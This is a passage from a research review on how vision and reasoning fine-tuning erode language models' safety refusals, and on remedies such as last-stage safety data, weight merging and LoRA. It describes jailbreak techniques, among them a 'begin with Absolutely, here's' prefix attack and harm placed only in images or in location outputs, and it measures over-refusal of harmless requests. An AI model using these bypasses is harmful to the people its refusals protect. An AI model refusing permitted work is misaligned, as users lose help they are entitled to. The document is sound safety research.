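Judging from the published figures, nearly nine tenths of the text average comes from WildJailbreak, a benchmark that disguises harmful requests using tricks people have tried against chat models. The ASR rose from 10.9% to 58.1% on WildJailbreak and from 6.5% to 26.2% on SORRY-Bench, a smaller but still bad increase.

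Some of the safety that LLaMA-2 lost may have been a general reluctance to answer, since the backbone refused 68% of harmless questions and the adapted model only 19.6%. The 68% figure is uncertain. *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost* (Zong, Bohdal and colleagues, 2024) reports that the same chat model refused about 32% of the harmless questions in XSTest. The two teams may have used different system prompts, which can greatly affect this kind of test. But a greater willingness to answer can't explain the result for Vicuna, whose text ASR rose from 11.6% to 58.7% while its over-refusal barely moved, from 27.3% to 25.3%.

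Zong and colleagues also compared LLaVA models with the Vicuna models they were built on, using text alone. For the version with 13 billion weights, the ASR on plain harmful requests rose only from 0.4% in Vicuna to 2.1% in LLaVA. When the request ended with an instruction to begin the answer with "Absolutely, here's", the ASR rose from 49.8% to 74.2%. The adapted model still refused nearly all plain requests, but its refusals were easier to bypass, which fits the finding that ordinary safety training mostly affects the first few words of an answer.

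A classifier flagged 247 examples in the original LLaVA data as unsafe, including sexual material and jailbreak prompts. When Lee and colleagues removed them and retrained the 13-billion-parameter model, the attack success rate under the "Absolutely" attack fell from 74.2% to 63.5%, still well above Vicuna's 49.8%. Filtering recovered a little under half of the safety lost relative to Vicuna, so it was worth doing, but Lee and colleagues are right that it isn't enough.

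Pantazopoulos, Parekh and colleagues (2024), in *Learning To See But Forgetting To Follow*, compared three vision-language models with the chat models they were built on: LLaVA-1.5 with Vicuna 13B, Qwen-VL-Chat with Qwen-Chat 7B, and InternLM-XComposer2 with InternLM2-Chat 7B. They asked each model 40 questions about prohibited activities, first plainly and then with four jailbreak prompts, and labelled 1,800 answers by hand. All three vision-language models gave more harmful answers than their backbones, although their connectors work in different ways. For LLaVA the gap was 27.5 percentage points with jailbreak prompts and 6 points without. Six points on 40 questions is only two or three answers, so I would rely only on the gap with jailbreak prompts.

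### Safety data mixed in or used last

Zong and colleagues built VLGuard because no safety dataset with images existed for training vision-language models. It has 2,000 training images, about half of them harmful. Each harmless image comes with a harmless question and a harmful one, while each harmful image has a single question and an answer that explains the problem. GPT-4 with vision wrote the questions and answers, about 3,000 pairs.

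Lee and colleagues used VLGuard in two ways, which gives a fairly direct comparison of where safety data should go. Mixing it into visual instruction tuning cut the image ASR for LLaMA-2 from 96.2% to 3.1% and barely reduced helpfulness, but text ASR stayed at 44.8%. Despite the low image average, ASR was 39.5% on SIUO, a benchmark in which the picture and the question are each harmless but dangerous together. Using the same data alone as a last stage brought text and image ASR to 0.7% and SIUO ASR to 7.2%.

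The proportions probably explain much of this difference. According to Zong and colleagues, VLGuard makes up about 0.3% of the data when it joins LLaVA's instruction tuning, so nearly every update trains the model to answer. In a separate last stage, every update comes from VLGuard, which would also explain the over-refusal. The last stage clearly added caution with Vicuna, where over-refusal reached 92.8%, compared with 27.3% for the backbone. The LLaMA-2 result alone could have reflected a return to the backbone's caution, since the rate of 73.2% was only slightly above the backbone's 68%.

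The drop in helpfulness from 64.3 to about 42 comes mostly from MME, a benchmark of questions with two possible answers, where accuracy fell from 61.2% to 2.0%. Accuracy on the other two benchmarks fell from 65.3% to 60.1% and from 67.1% to 64.3%. Guessing on MME should give about 50%, so a score of 2% suggests that the model gave answers the scoring program couldn't match, perhaps because it refused or explained instead of choosing, and that it probably hadn't lost its ability to interpret images.

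Much of this damage looks avoidable. Zong and colleagues fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5-7B on VLGuard as a last stage, with and without ordinary examples alongside it:

| Last-stage data | Harmless XSTest questions answered | Harmful XSTest questions answered | Helpfulness with images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original LLaVA) | 91.2% | 26.5% | 61.4 |
| VLGuard alone | 41.6% | 0.0% | 61.6 |
| VLGuard and 5,000 LLaVA examples | 80.8% | 6.0% | 62.8 |
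| VLGuard and 5,000 text-only Alpaca examples | 81.1% | 8.5% | 61.5 |

Adding 5,000 ordinary examples removed most of the over-refusal, but some harmful answers came back. Lee and colleagues don't describe adding ordinary examples in their last-stage run, so they may have compared mixing with an unusually crude form of last-stage training.

Zong and colleagues found little difference between mixing safety data into instruction tuning and adding it in a separate last stage, once that last stage included ordinary data. With VLGuard mixed into instruction tuning, LLaVA-1.5-7B answered 82.4% of harmless XSTest questions and 4.0% of harmful ones. The "Absolutely" attack succeeded 10.6% of the time against this version and 13.1% against the last-stage version. Both versions resisted every request in FigStep, a benchmark that puts harmful instructions inside images. These results differ from those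 of Lee and colleagues mainly on text. Lee and colleagues used WildJailbreak prompts, which are harder than plain requests, and the mixed model still failed on nearly half of them. For models of this size, a small amount of safety data works at either stage against simple attacks, but the evidence on disguised text requests favours a separate last stage.

Pantazopoulos and colleagues concluded more broadly from their results that models become misaligned when developers leave safety out of "all—or, at least, final—stages" of training. They recommend safety at every stage for a model trained from scratch. Because that is expensive, they accept a pretrained backbone with safety in the final stage as a practical alternative. Their experiment compared backbones with finished models and did not vary the stage at which safety data was used, so it supports their explanation of the misalignment better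 than their recommendations. They also suggest replaying old safety examples during visual training, updating only a small isolated set of weights for vision, or using distillation, which later researchers have used to transfer safety from a text model to Qwen2.5-VL.

### Preference tuning with and without images

LLaMA-2 Chat had already gone through reinforcement learning for safety, which would have made it hard to isolate the effect of preference tuning. Lee and colleagues therefore switched to Tulu-2 7B, which has the same architecture but had received only supervised fine-tuning. They applied the LLaVA recipe and then ran DPO on either SafeRLHF, which has pairs of text answers with one marked as safer, or SPA-VL, which has similar pairs about images.

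| Model | Text ASR | Image ASR | Over-refusal | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu-2 after the LLaVA recipe | 64.7% | 95.4% | 14.4% | 65.3 |
| With text-only pairs (SafeRLHF) | 40.9% | 90.8% | 18.8% | 63.4 |
| With multimodal pairs (SPA-VL) | 19.5% | 14.0% | 42.0% | 61.3 |

DPO on text-only pairs hardly helped with images, which is unsurprising because the loss was computed without any images. Supervised training had the same limit. When Zong and colleagues replaced VLGuard with a text-only safety dataset, plain harmful text requests stopped working altogether, but FigStep still succeeded 87% of the time, down from 90.4%.

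Safety training transferred better from multimodal data to text than from text to multimodal inputs. Training on SPA-VL, which includes images, lowered text ASR more than training on the text-only SafeRLHF did. This suggests that a developer who can use only one safety dataset for a vision-language model should choose one with images. It doesn't prove that multimodal pairs are generally better for text, because the two datasets differ in more than their images.

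SPA-VL tripled over-refusal, and most of the lost helpfulness again came from MME, where the score fell from 63.2% to 50.2%. VLGuard alone lowered the MME score much further, to 2.0%, but left the model safer than SPA-VL did. In Lee and colleagues' tests, neither method produced a model that was safe, willing to answer harmless questions and good with images.

### Safety layers and merged weights

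The language model LLaMA-2 7B processes text through a stack of 32 layers. Earlier work had identified layers 6 to 14 as "safety layers", which are especially important for recognising and refusing harmful requests. Lee and colleagues suspected that visual training damages these layers.

They gave the same harmful questions to LLaMA-2 Chat and its adapted version, and used cosine similarity to compare the two models' internal states at each layer. A value of 1 means two vectors point in the same direction, and 0 means they are unrelated. Similarity was close to 1 in the first layers, about 0.5 in the safety layers and about 0.2 near the top. This is weak evidence on its own, because each layer works on the output of the one below, so differences can accumulate even if the important change happened early.

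Freezing different layers during visual instruction tuning is a better test:

| Frozen layers | Text ASR | Image ASR | Over-refusal | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.6% | 97.3% | 25.1% | 64.3 |
| 0 to 5 | 65.3% | 98.4% | 21.3% | 65.1 |
| 6 to 14 | 41.3% | 91.5% | 27.4% | 65.2 |
| 15 to 31 | 61.6% | 97.9% | 26.1% | 48.3 |

Safety improved only when layers 6 to 14 were frozen. Freezing the 17 upper layers left more of the backbone unchanged but didn't improve safety, so the location of the frozen weights matters as well as their number. Even with layers 6 to 14 frozen, the text ASR was 41.3%, far above the backbone's 10.4%, and the image ASR hardly changed. The paper doesn't explain why the unfrozen model's text ASR differs from the 54.4% in the main experiment. Changes in the safety layers seem to account for part of the lost text safety and very little of the image problem,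 which makes sense if these layers had learned to refuse only text.

For a remedy, Lee and colleagues turned to weight merging, which combines the weights of two trained models into one. They started from the adapted LLaMA-2 model, with weights $\theta_V$, and made two versions of it. Training on VLGuard gave the safe but over-cautious version, $\theta_S$. Training on 46,000 conversations about images gave a helpful but unsafe one, $\theta_C$. The merged weights are

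$$0.4\,\theta_S + 0.6\,\theta_C \;=\; \theta_V + 0.4\,(\theta_S - \theta_V) + 0.6\,(\theta_C - \theta_V)$$

As the right-hand side shows, merging adds 40% of the change from safety training and 60% of the change from chat training to the common ancestor. This only requires averaging the weights, with no further training.

The merged model had a text ASR of 0.31%, an image ASR of 0.72% and a helpfulness score of 61.6. It kept all the safety with less than half of the weight change from safety training, and it recovered nearly all the helpfulness that the last-stage model had lost. More elaborate merging methods gave similar results.

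The result was weaker with Vicuna. Text ASR was 0.79% and image ASR 1.12%, and over-refusal fell from 92.8% to 31.1%, close to the backbone's rate. But helpfulness was 49.4, compared with 61.1 before any safety training. Lee and colleagues also chose the 40% share by trying several ratios on the same benchmarks they report, using a score that left out over-refusal. A developer with a different model would have to search for a ratio again and could get worse results.

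Merging still counts as enforcing safety at the last stage, because the safety comes from a final stage of training on VLGuard. Averaging the weights then removes much of the excess caution. Lee and colleagues don't report testing the merged model after further fine-tuning, so its safety might be as easy to undo as that of the original LLaMA-2 Chat.

### Blank images and the shift in internal states

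Changed weights are only one possible cause of unsafe answers. In *Unraveling and Mitigating Safety Alignment Degradation of Vision-Language Models*, Liu, Shang and colleagues (2024) kept the weights fixed and varied the input. They used VLSafe, which pairs 1,110 harmful questions with harmless images. A model can answer each question without using the image. The table shows the share of unsafe answers.

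| Input | LLaVA-1.5-7B | LLaVA-1.5-13B |
|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 1.9% | 0.7% |
| Question with a caption in place of the image | 5.5% | 1.3% |
| Question with the original image | 61.5% | 31.8% |
| Question with a blank image | 56.9% | 38.5% |

A blank image raised the unsafe rate about thirtyfold in the smaller model, so the content of the picture can't be the main cause.

Liu and colleagues treat the first row as the safety of the backbone, but it comes from the finished vision-language model, tested without an image after visual instruction tuning had changed its weights. The tuned model could therefore still refuse plain harmful text and lost that ability only when a picture was present. The damage to text safety that Lee and colleagues measured was mostly on disguised requests. On a second set, made of jailbreak prompts, Liu and colleagues found that the image had a smaller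 effect. LLaVA-7B gave unsafe answers to 12.7% of these prompts without an image and 21.5% with one.

Their explanation is that an image moves the model's internal states away from the region where its safety training took place. When they reduced the states at the top layer to two dimensions and plotted them, inputs with images and inputs without them formed separate clusters. To test whether this shift causes the unsafe answers, they reversed it while the model was running. For each question they computed three internal states: $h_o$ with the original image, $h_c$ with a meaningless image, and $h_t$ with text alone. The corrected state is

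$$h^* = h_o + \alpha\,(h_t - h_c)$$

The difference $h_t - h_c$ is the effect of removing an image that has no content. Adding it to $h_o$ should cancel the effect of having an image at all while keeping the information about what this particular image shows. With a correction computed separately for each question, LLaVA-7B's unsafe rate fell from 61.5% to 3.15%. Accuracy on a set of science questions fell from 68.0% to 66.1%. Setting $\alpha$ to 2 shifted the states too far and made the model's answers worse.

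This is good causal evidence that the shift matters, and it means a provider can recover some of the backbone's safety without any training. However, the correction has to run on every request, which takes additional computation. It also addresses only one of the two problems with images. In all the harmful requests tested, the harm was in the text. If the harm is only in the picture, there is no reason to expect that moving the model closer to its text-only state would make it refuse.

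### What has changed in newer models

The models in these experiments date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones handle part of the problem much better. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, tested ten models with 2 to 32 billion weights. They combined different kinds of question and image for 472 harmful intentions. The table shows how often five of the models refused. In the last two columns, the question is only a request to list the steps of the activity in the image, so all the harmful content is in the image.

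| Model | Harmful question, no image | Harmful question, harmful image | Neutral question, harmful picture | Neutral question, harmful words in the image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 90.7% | 76.9% | 62.1% | 78.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 97.0% | 98.1% | 89.2% | 95.1% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 92.3% | 91.5% | 57.8% | 89.2% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 94.5% | 99.5% | 89.1% | 99.5% |
| GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking | 79.2% | 67.8% | 10.4% | 61.7% |

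Most of the ten models refuse harmful questions about as reliably with an image as without one. Qwen3-VL-8B refused 98.5% of these questions even with a blank image, the input that had undermined LLaVA's refusals. Qwen2.5-VL-7B and GLM-4.1V refuse less often when an image is added, but the drop is small compared with those seen in 2024. These results limit the older findings by showing that a model built on a text backbone doesn't have to lose its refusals when given an irrelevant image. The study tested released models, so it can't show which training stage made the difference.

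Models still have trouble with requests whose harm appears only in the image. Refusal rates for these requests ranged from 10.4% to 93.4% across the ten models, and every model refused more often when the image contained harmful words instead of a harmful scene. The models seem to read the words and refuse them much as they would refuse a text request.

To find the cause, Li and colleagues searched the models for individual neurons (single numbers inside a layer) whose values drive refusals. With text, they found about 88 per model, less than 0.01% of the total. Replacing these neurons' values with their averages on safe requests lowered refusals by 9 to 33 percentage points. The same search with harmful images found zero to nine neurons per model, and suppressing those had no consistent effect. The pattern also held in models whose developers describe them as natively multimodal, so attaching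 vision late can't be the whole explanation.

Safety training can fail to cover new kinds of output, just as it can fail to cover new kinds of input. Some vision-language models can answer with a point or a box on the image, which a robot or a program can then act on. In *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models*, Shayegani, Krishna and colleagues (2026) asked five current models each harmful question twice, once asking for an answer in words and once for a location. One question was which object to put on a fast conveyor belt so that it would hit someone.

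| Type of harm | Average refusal, answer in words | Average refusal, point or box |
|---|---|---|
| Direct harm | 62.9% | 19.4% |
| Social stereotypes | 75.9% | 16.7% |
| Physical danger around robots | 43.8% | 12.7% |

All five models refused less often when asked for a location. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the safest, but its refusal rate on the robot questions fell from 86.0% to 39.6%. Instructing the models to refuse dangerous requests reduced the drop in refusals for some of them but did not eliminate it for any.

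Shayegani and colleagues then fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-8B, training only the backbone, and varied the form of the safety data. When all the refusals were answers to ordinary questions, the model refused only 0% to 3% of requests for locations, even fewer than before. When all the refusals were responses to requests for locations, it refused 71% to 94% of those requests, and its refusals in words also improved. So safety training at the end can work on a current model with 8 billion weights, provided the data covers the new kind of output.

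Over-refusal also remains a problem. Training on location refusals alone raised the refusal rate on MOSSBench, a set of harmless questions about images, from 15.3% to 55.0%. Training on a mixture of both kinds of refusal raised it only to 24.7%. Shayegani and colleagues also cite Rong and colleagues, who found that the reasoning version of Qwen3-VL-8B refused 21% of these questions before training on VLGuard and 95% after.

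Another of the five models, VisionReasoner-7B, writes out its reasoning before it gives a location. On the questions about social stereotypes, its reasoning supported refusing 64.5% of the time, but the model still marked a target on the image in more than 99% of cases.

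## Reasoning training, and safety added after it

A reasoning model writes a long chain of thought, called a trace, before its final answer. Developers teach this by fine-tuning a model on worked solutions, by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, or both. As with visual instruction tuning, the new stage often starts from a model that already refuses harmful requests, and the new training data has little to do with safety. The trace is also a new kind of output, so a model can work out how to make a poison in its trace and then refuse in its final answer. Users of open models can read both.

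### OLMo 3, stage by stage

The earlier table of OLMo 3 results left out the DPO checkpoints and the RL-Zero models, which the Allen Institute trained from the base model by reinforcement learning, without SFT or DPO. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* measured all twelve versions with 7 billion weights. In the first two columns, Claude Haiku 4.5 judged whether each final answer gave harmful help. The last column comes from SORRY-Bench's smaller judge model.

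| Checkpoint | SORRY-Bench | AILuminate | SORRY-Bench, own judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 39.0% | 35.4% | 55.4% |
| Instruct, after SFT | 3.0% | 4.8% | 14.2% |
| Instruct, after DPO | 5.3% | 8.9% | 24.9% |
| Instruct, after RL | 3.9% | 9.8% | 24.1% |
| Think, after SFT | 8.9% | 13.8% | 34.9% |
| Think, after DPO | 12.2% | 18.2% | 46.3% |
| Think, after RL | 7.6% | 15.3% | 34.6% |
| RL-Zero, instruction following | 10.3% | 13.9% | 18.1% |
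| RL-Zero, mixed | 20.2% | 25.8% | 37.2% |
| RL-Zero, code | 25.7% | 32.8% | 47.3% |
| RL-Zero, mathematics | 35.1% | 39.2% | 44.1% |
| RL-Zero, general | 55.7% | 59.3% | 89.0% |

The two judges' estimates of the unsafe answer rate differ widely. For the finished Instruct model, one rated 3.9% of answers unsafe and the other 24.1%. But by both judges' ratings, SFT greatly reduced the rate, DPO raised it in both branches, and each Think checkpoint was less safe than the Instruct checkpoint from the same stage.

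Some of the smaller differences are probably noise. The researchers took one answer per request, and no human checked the labels. Between SFT and the end of training, the Instruct rate on SORRY-Bench rose by 0.9 points, or about four requests out of 436. The same SFT checkpoint's rate varied by more than that, from 3.0% to 4.1%, when the researchers ran it at different sampling temperatures up to 1.0. The rise on AILuminate, from 4.8% to 9.8%, is much less likely to be noise because it amounts to about 60 requests out of 1,200.

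The final Think model was less safe than the final Instruct model by 3.7 points on SORRY-Bench and 5.6 on AILuminate. Both gaps are unlikely to be due to chance, though the branches differ in more than reasoning. The Instruct row also favours late safety training. The Instruct SFT started from the Think SFT checkpoint, so a further stage with its own safety data followed reasoning training, and the unsafe rate fell from 8.9% to 3.0% on SORRY-Bench and from 13.8% to 4.8% on AILuminate. That stage also taught the model to answer without a long trace, so the safety data may not explain the whole drop.

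The RL-Zero models differ from one another more than the two main branches do. Reinforcement learning on instruction following cut the base model's unsafe rate to about a quarter on SORRY-Bench and two fifths on AILuminate, while the general version was less safe than the base model on both. A low unsafe rate doesn't necessarily mean the model refuses, since an answer with no useful harmful content also counts as safe. The effect of reinforcement learning on safety evidently depends on which behavior is rewarded and on the starting model.

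### Longer thinking with the same weights

Part of the difference between reasoning models and ordinary ones may arise when people use them. Alibaba's Qwen3 models can answer directly or think first, with the same weights, so switching modes changes nothing about the training. *Evaluation and Restoration* compared the two modes on the same requests:

| Qwen3 model | Unsafe answers, thinking off | Unsafe answers, thinking on |
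|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 47.1% | 52.8% |
| 1.7B | 31.7% | 40.8% |
| 4B | 16.4% | 18.9% |
| 8B | 18.3% | 20.0% |

The difference for the largest model could be chance. When the researchers also counted harmful content in the trace, thinking raised the unsafe rate at every size, by 5 to 13 points. *Beyond SFT* (Jia, Baracaldo and Liu, 2025) reports a similar effect in Qwen3-8B on AttaQ, a test where a higher score is safer. On requests involving deception, the model scored 0.90 without thinking and 0.71 with it. A developer who tests only the direct mode would miss this effect.

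Comparisons between separate models can exaggerate the effect of reasoning training. Jia and colleagues also compared Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an ordinary chat model, with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which learned to reason from traces written by DeepSeek's much larger R1. The chat model scored 0.91 on deception and the reasoning model scored 0.35. But DeepSeek built the reasoning model from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model, not from the chat model. The reasoning model never had the chat model's safety training, so reasoning training can't have removed it.

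### Harmless reasoning data as a cause

A better test starts from a chat model and adds only reasoning data. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) did this in *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty*, fine-tuning the Instruct versions of Qwen2.5-3B and 7B on 10,000 mathematics, code and general problems with long reasoning traces. The harmful rate is the share of 300 harmful requests that the model fulfilled, as judged by GPT-4o-mini. SafetyBench is a multiple-choice test of safety knowledge, GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions, and AIME is a mathematics competition for American school students. The "penalty" rows show results with the researchers' remedy.

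| Model | Harmful rate | SafetyBench | GPQA | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, start | 10.0% | 69.1 | 29.7 | 4.2 | 0.4 |
| 3B, reasoning data | 20.3% | 57.9 | 28.6 | 5.8 | 4.2 |
| 3B, with penalty | 10.0% | 69.6 | 25.9 | 3.8 | 2.5 |
| 7B, start | 13.3% | 79.5 | 33.3 | 10.4 | 10.4 |
| 7B, reasoning data | 25.3% | 76.5 | 35.7 | 10.8 | 7.5 |
| 7B, with penalty | 11.3% | 79.4 | 31.3 | 15.0 | 9.6 |

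The harmful rate roughly doubled in both models, although the reasoning data contained nothing harmful. The models showed no consistent gain in reasoning. GPQA rose by 2.4 points in one model and fell by 1.1 in the other, and the AIME 2024 scores changed by less than the variation between repeated runs. On AIME 2025, the 3B model gained 3.8 points, about one problem out of 30, while the 7B model lost 2.9. So the loss of safety is hard to describe as a tradeoff for greater ability, and looks more like the damage that ordinary fine-tuning does to chat models.

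Zhu and colleagues did not find the effect in two runs on Qwen2.5-14B, in Google's Gemma 3 4B or Mistral's Ministral 3 3B, or when they trained Qwen2.5-3B on a different mathematics set. They counted the effect only if safety fell *and* reasoning held up, so a negative result doesn't necessarily mean that safety held up. The run on the other mathematics set didn't count because reasoning got worse, and safety may or may not have fallen too. Ministral is a clearer exception because its harmful rate didn't rise.

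To find out what had changed, the researchers gave the starting model 520 harmful requests, each once with a stock refusal and once with a compliant reply. The average difference between the two sets of internal states at layer $\ell$ gives a "safety direction" $\hat S_\ell$, which points from compliance towards refusal. They then measured how far fine-tuning moved the model along it:

$$d_\ell = (h_\ell^{\text{new}} - h_\ell^{\text{start}})\cdot \hat S_\ell$$

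Here $h_\ell$ is the internal state at layer $\ell$ before or after training. In the 7B model, $d_\ell$ was negative in all the layers that seemed most involved in refusing, so the states there had moved away from refusal. In the 3B model, the states moved toward refusal in some layers and away from it in others. A simple classifier could still tell harmful requests from harmless ones with 98% accuracy using the internal states, so the models had not lost the ability to recognise harm. A second classifier, meant to predict from the same states whether the model would refuse, did no better than always guessing the more common outcome.

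The remedy adds a penalty on this movement to the usual next-token loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}} + \gamma\,\frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{\ell \in M} d_\ell^{\,2}$$

$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}$ is the ordinary loss on the reasoning data, $M$ is the set of layers under the penalty, and $\gamma$ sets the penalty's strength. Penalising five layers was enough for the 7B model. For the 3B model, penalising seven layers stopped the movement in those layers, but the model still gave harmful answers because the later layers kept moving. Extending the penalty to 14 layers restored safety.

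This is a fairly pure case of every-stage enforcement, since the reasoning stage has its own safety term and no repair follows. The method needs harmful requests to find the direction, but it never trains the model on refusals. The resulting models scored about 2 to 4 points lower on GPQA than the starting models. Zhu and colleagues also found that the penalty made the 7B model safer by discouraging the long traces that the reasoning data was supposed to teach.

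### Safety training last, and what it costs

The case for enforcing safety at the final stage is strong here. If reasoning training can weaken refusals differently from model to model, the developer can finish it, see what broke and repair that. The repair can also be small. Training on STAR-1, a set of 1,000 harmful requests with careful safety reasoning, raised the average safety rate of an R1-distilled model with 7 billion weights from 45.4% to 93.3%, according to published results collected in *Evaluation and Restoration*.

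The main objection to adding safety training after reasoning training is that it damages reasoning. Huang and colleagues named this loss in their 2025 paper *Safety Tax*. According to *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (Xue and Mirzasoleiman, 2025), Huang's team fine-tuned all the weights of reasoning models on DirectRefusal, a dataset in which each answer consists of one short thought, "I should not answer this question!", and a refusal. The models became safer, but their reasoning scores fell.

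This data teaches a reasoning model to think for one sentence and refuse, so some damage is unsurprising. Some of the lower scores may also reflect refusals, which count the same as wrong answers, rather than lost ability. Xue and Mirzasoleiman report that fully fine-tuned models often refused ordinary coding problems unless the test supplied the beginning of the answer.

Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *THINKSAFE*, measured both kinds of drawback on small Qwen3 models. The table's first three columns show harmful-response rates. Over-refusal is measured on XSTest, and reasoning is the average accuracy on four tests of mathematics and science. ThinkSafe is the paper's own method.

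| Model | HarmBench | StrongReject | WildJailbreak | Over-refusal | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 68.4% | 66.5% | 52.8% | 5.2% | 45.0 |
| With DirectRefusal | 43.9% | 11.8% | 36.3% | 83.6% | 40.6 |
| With STAR-1 | 56.6% | 38.0% | 50.6% | 22.4% | 41.7 |
| With ThinkSafe | 40.4% | 33.9% | 38.0% | 6.4% | 44.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 52.7% | 36.1% | 51.1% | 1.2% | 64.9 |
| With DirectRefusal | 38.5% | 5.8% | 35.8% | 61.6% | 64.0 |
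| With STAR-1 | 37.4% | 7.7% | 46.6% | 10.8% | 65.0 |
| With ThinkSafe | 28.7% | 9.6% | 29.2% | 2.0% | 64.4 |

DirectRefusal lowered reasoning scores by 4.3 points in the smallest model, 0.9 in the 1.7B model and only 0.2 in a 4B model. Its effect on harmless requests was much worse. The 4B model refused 32% of them, up from 0.8%. At these sizes, a developer who checked only the reasoning scores would have missed most of the damage.

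### Low-rank updates

Xue and Mirzasoleiman suspected that full fine-tuning damages reasoning because it changes the weights in many more ways than safety requires. They used LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a common method that freezes each weight matrix $W$ and trains a small correction to it:

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

If $W$ has $d$ rows and $k$ columns, $B$ is $d \times r$ and $A$ is $r \times k$. The rank $r$ limits how many independent directions the correction can use, and $\alpha$ scales the correction. A large matrix in a 14-billion-weight Qwen model is 5,120 by 13,824 and holds about 71 million weights. With $r = 1$, LoRA trains 18,944 numbers instead.

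The experiments used three DeepSeek-R1 distilled models, with 7, 8 and 14 billion weights, trained on DirectRefusal. Rank-1 LoRA made the models about as safe as full fine-tuning did on two sets of plain harmful requests. It also kept accuracy on science, mathematics and coding close to that of the original models, while full fine-tuning clearly reduced it. With LoRA, the 7B model improved in some cases, and the 14B model lost a little on coding. Training only the middle third of the 14B model's layers worked nearly as well as training all of them.

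The researchers explain this with a simplified model in which both reasoning and safety are linear prediction tasks. If the rank is at least $r_s$, the number of directions that the safety task needs, the error on reasoning after safety training is at most about

$$C \cdot \frac{r - r_s}{D}$$

where $C$ is the error of a model that has learned nothing and $D$ measures how many directions the reasoning ability is spread over. Suppose the rank is one higher than necessary. With $D = 118.5$, the error is at most about 0.8% of $C$, but with $D = 1.2$ the bound is 83%. The extra rank does less harm to an ability that is spread widely. Full fine-tuning, in the same model, forgets the first task completely.

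The theory assumes that the two tasks depend on unrelated directions in the input, but Zhu and colleagues' measurements suggest that real models don't quite meet this assumption. In their Qwen models, the direction associated with correct reasoning pointed slightly away from refusal across most of the layers. The overlap was small, so low-rank training could still avoid most of the damage. Xue and Mirzasoleiman also found that LoRA gave a poor trade-off on Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, an ordinary chat model. They think this is because instruction following is spread over fewer directions than reasoning, but the model was also much smaller than the others, so its size may be the cause.

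Over-refusal is a bigger worry. Xue and Mirzasoleiman tested harmful requests and reasoning problems, but not harmless requests that sound dangerous. Lee, Park and colleagues report using LoRA throughout their experiments, and after DirectRefusal their 1.7B model kept nearly all its reasoning ability but refused 61.6% of harmless requests. They used a rank of 32 and trained different matrices, so rank 1 might do better. But low-rank updates can evidently protect reasoning scores and still leave a model that refuses too many harmless requests for people to want to use it.

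### Reinforcement learning in place of example answers

Jia and colleagues used the requests from STAR-1 but not its answers. Their models wrote their own traces and answers, and a general-purpose reward model scored them. Training then made higher-scoring responses more likely, with a KL penalty to keep the model near its starting point. In the table, AttaQ is a score from 0 to 1, and AIR-Bench is the share of harmful requests refused. SafeChain is another set of example traces for safety.

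| Model | AttaQ | AIR-Bench | GPQA | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.37 | 0.26 | 49.2 | 46.3 |
| SFT on SafeChain | 0.37 | 0.25 | 48.5 | 42.6 |
| SFT on STAR-1 | 0.76 | 0.59 | 47.5 | 46.9 |
| RL on STAR-1 requests | 0.78 | 0.66 | 49.7 | 49.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking | 0.73 | 0.40 | 59.5 | 74.2 |
| SFT on SafeChain | 0.49 | 0.29 | 57.0 | 67.6 |
| SFT on STAR-1 | 0.78 | 0.51 | 59.8 | 74.7 |
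| RL on STAR-1 requests | 0.81 | 0.58 | 58.3 | 75.2 |

Reinforcement learning was safest for both models, and it didn't reduce the distilled model's reasoning performance. The gain of 3.2 points on AIME is about one problem out of 30, so it is weak evidence of improvement. For Qwen3-8B, GPQA fell slightly under reinforcement learning and rose slightly under supervised fine-tuning.

The choice of example data mattered far more than the choice between SFT and RL. STAR-1 and SafeChain are both meant to teach safe reasoning, but SafeChain left the first model no safer and made the second considerably worse. Lee, Park and colleagues also found that training Qwen3-4B on SafeChain raised its rate of harmful responses on StrongReject from 8.3% to 41.2%. Even good examples don't suit every model. STAR-1 raised the AttaQ score by 0.39 for the distilled model but by only 0.02 for IBM's Granite 4.0 Tiny,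 perhaps because the examples came from DeepSeek-R1 and resembled what the distilled model already wrote.

That gives a plausible reason for RL's small advantage, since a model that learns from its own answers doesn't have to imitate anyone else's. To see the effect on reasoning, Jia and colleagues measured how uncertain the distilled model was about the next token at points where it writes "wait" or "alternatively". On harmful requests, RL cut the average uncertainty from 0.24 bits to 0.09. On AIME problems, RL left it near its original level, 3.00 against 3.12, while SFT lowered it to 2.73. The RL model seems to have kept more of its tendency to explore different solutions to hard problems.

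However, AIR-Bench rewards refusal, and neither safety test would penalise a model for refusing too much. The researchers also did not test the models against deliberate attacks. Their results are good evidence that safety training can follow reasoning training in models with 7 to 8 billion weights without lowering test scores, but weaker evidence that the finished models are pleasant to use or hard to jailbreak.

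### Safety data written by the model itself

ThinkSafe gets much of the same benefit without reinforcement learning. A frozen copy of the model receives each harmful request with an added instruction to refuse it, and writes a reasoning trace and an answer. It also answers harmless requests, with no added instruction. A separate safety classifier discards anything unsafe. The developer then fine-tunes the model on what is left, with the instruction to refuse removed, so the model learns to refuse without being told to.

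The idea depends on the model still recognising harm when it complies, which fits Zhu and colleagues' finding that a classifier could read the harm from the model's internal states. It also has a mathematical motivation. Let $p$ be the model's own distribution over answers to some request, $a$ the share that pass the safety filter, and $p^+$ the distribution of those that pass. For any other distribution $q$ made up entirely of passing answers,

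$$\text{KL}(q \,\|\, p) = -\log a + \text{KL}(q \,\|\, p^+)$$

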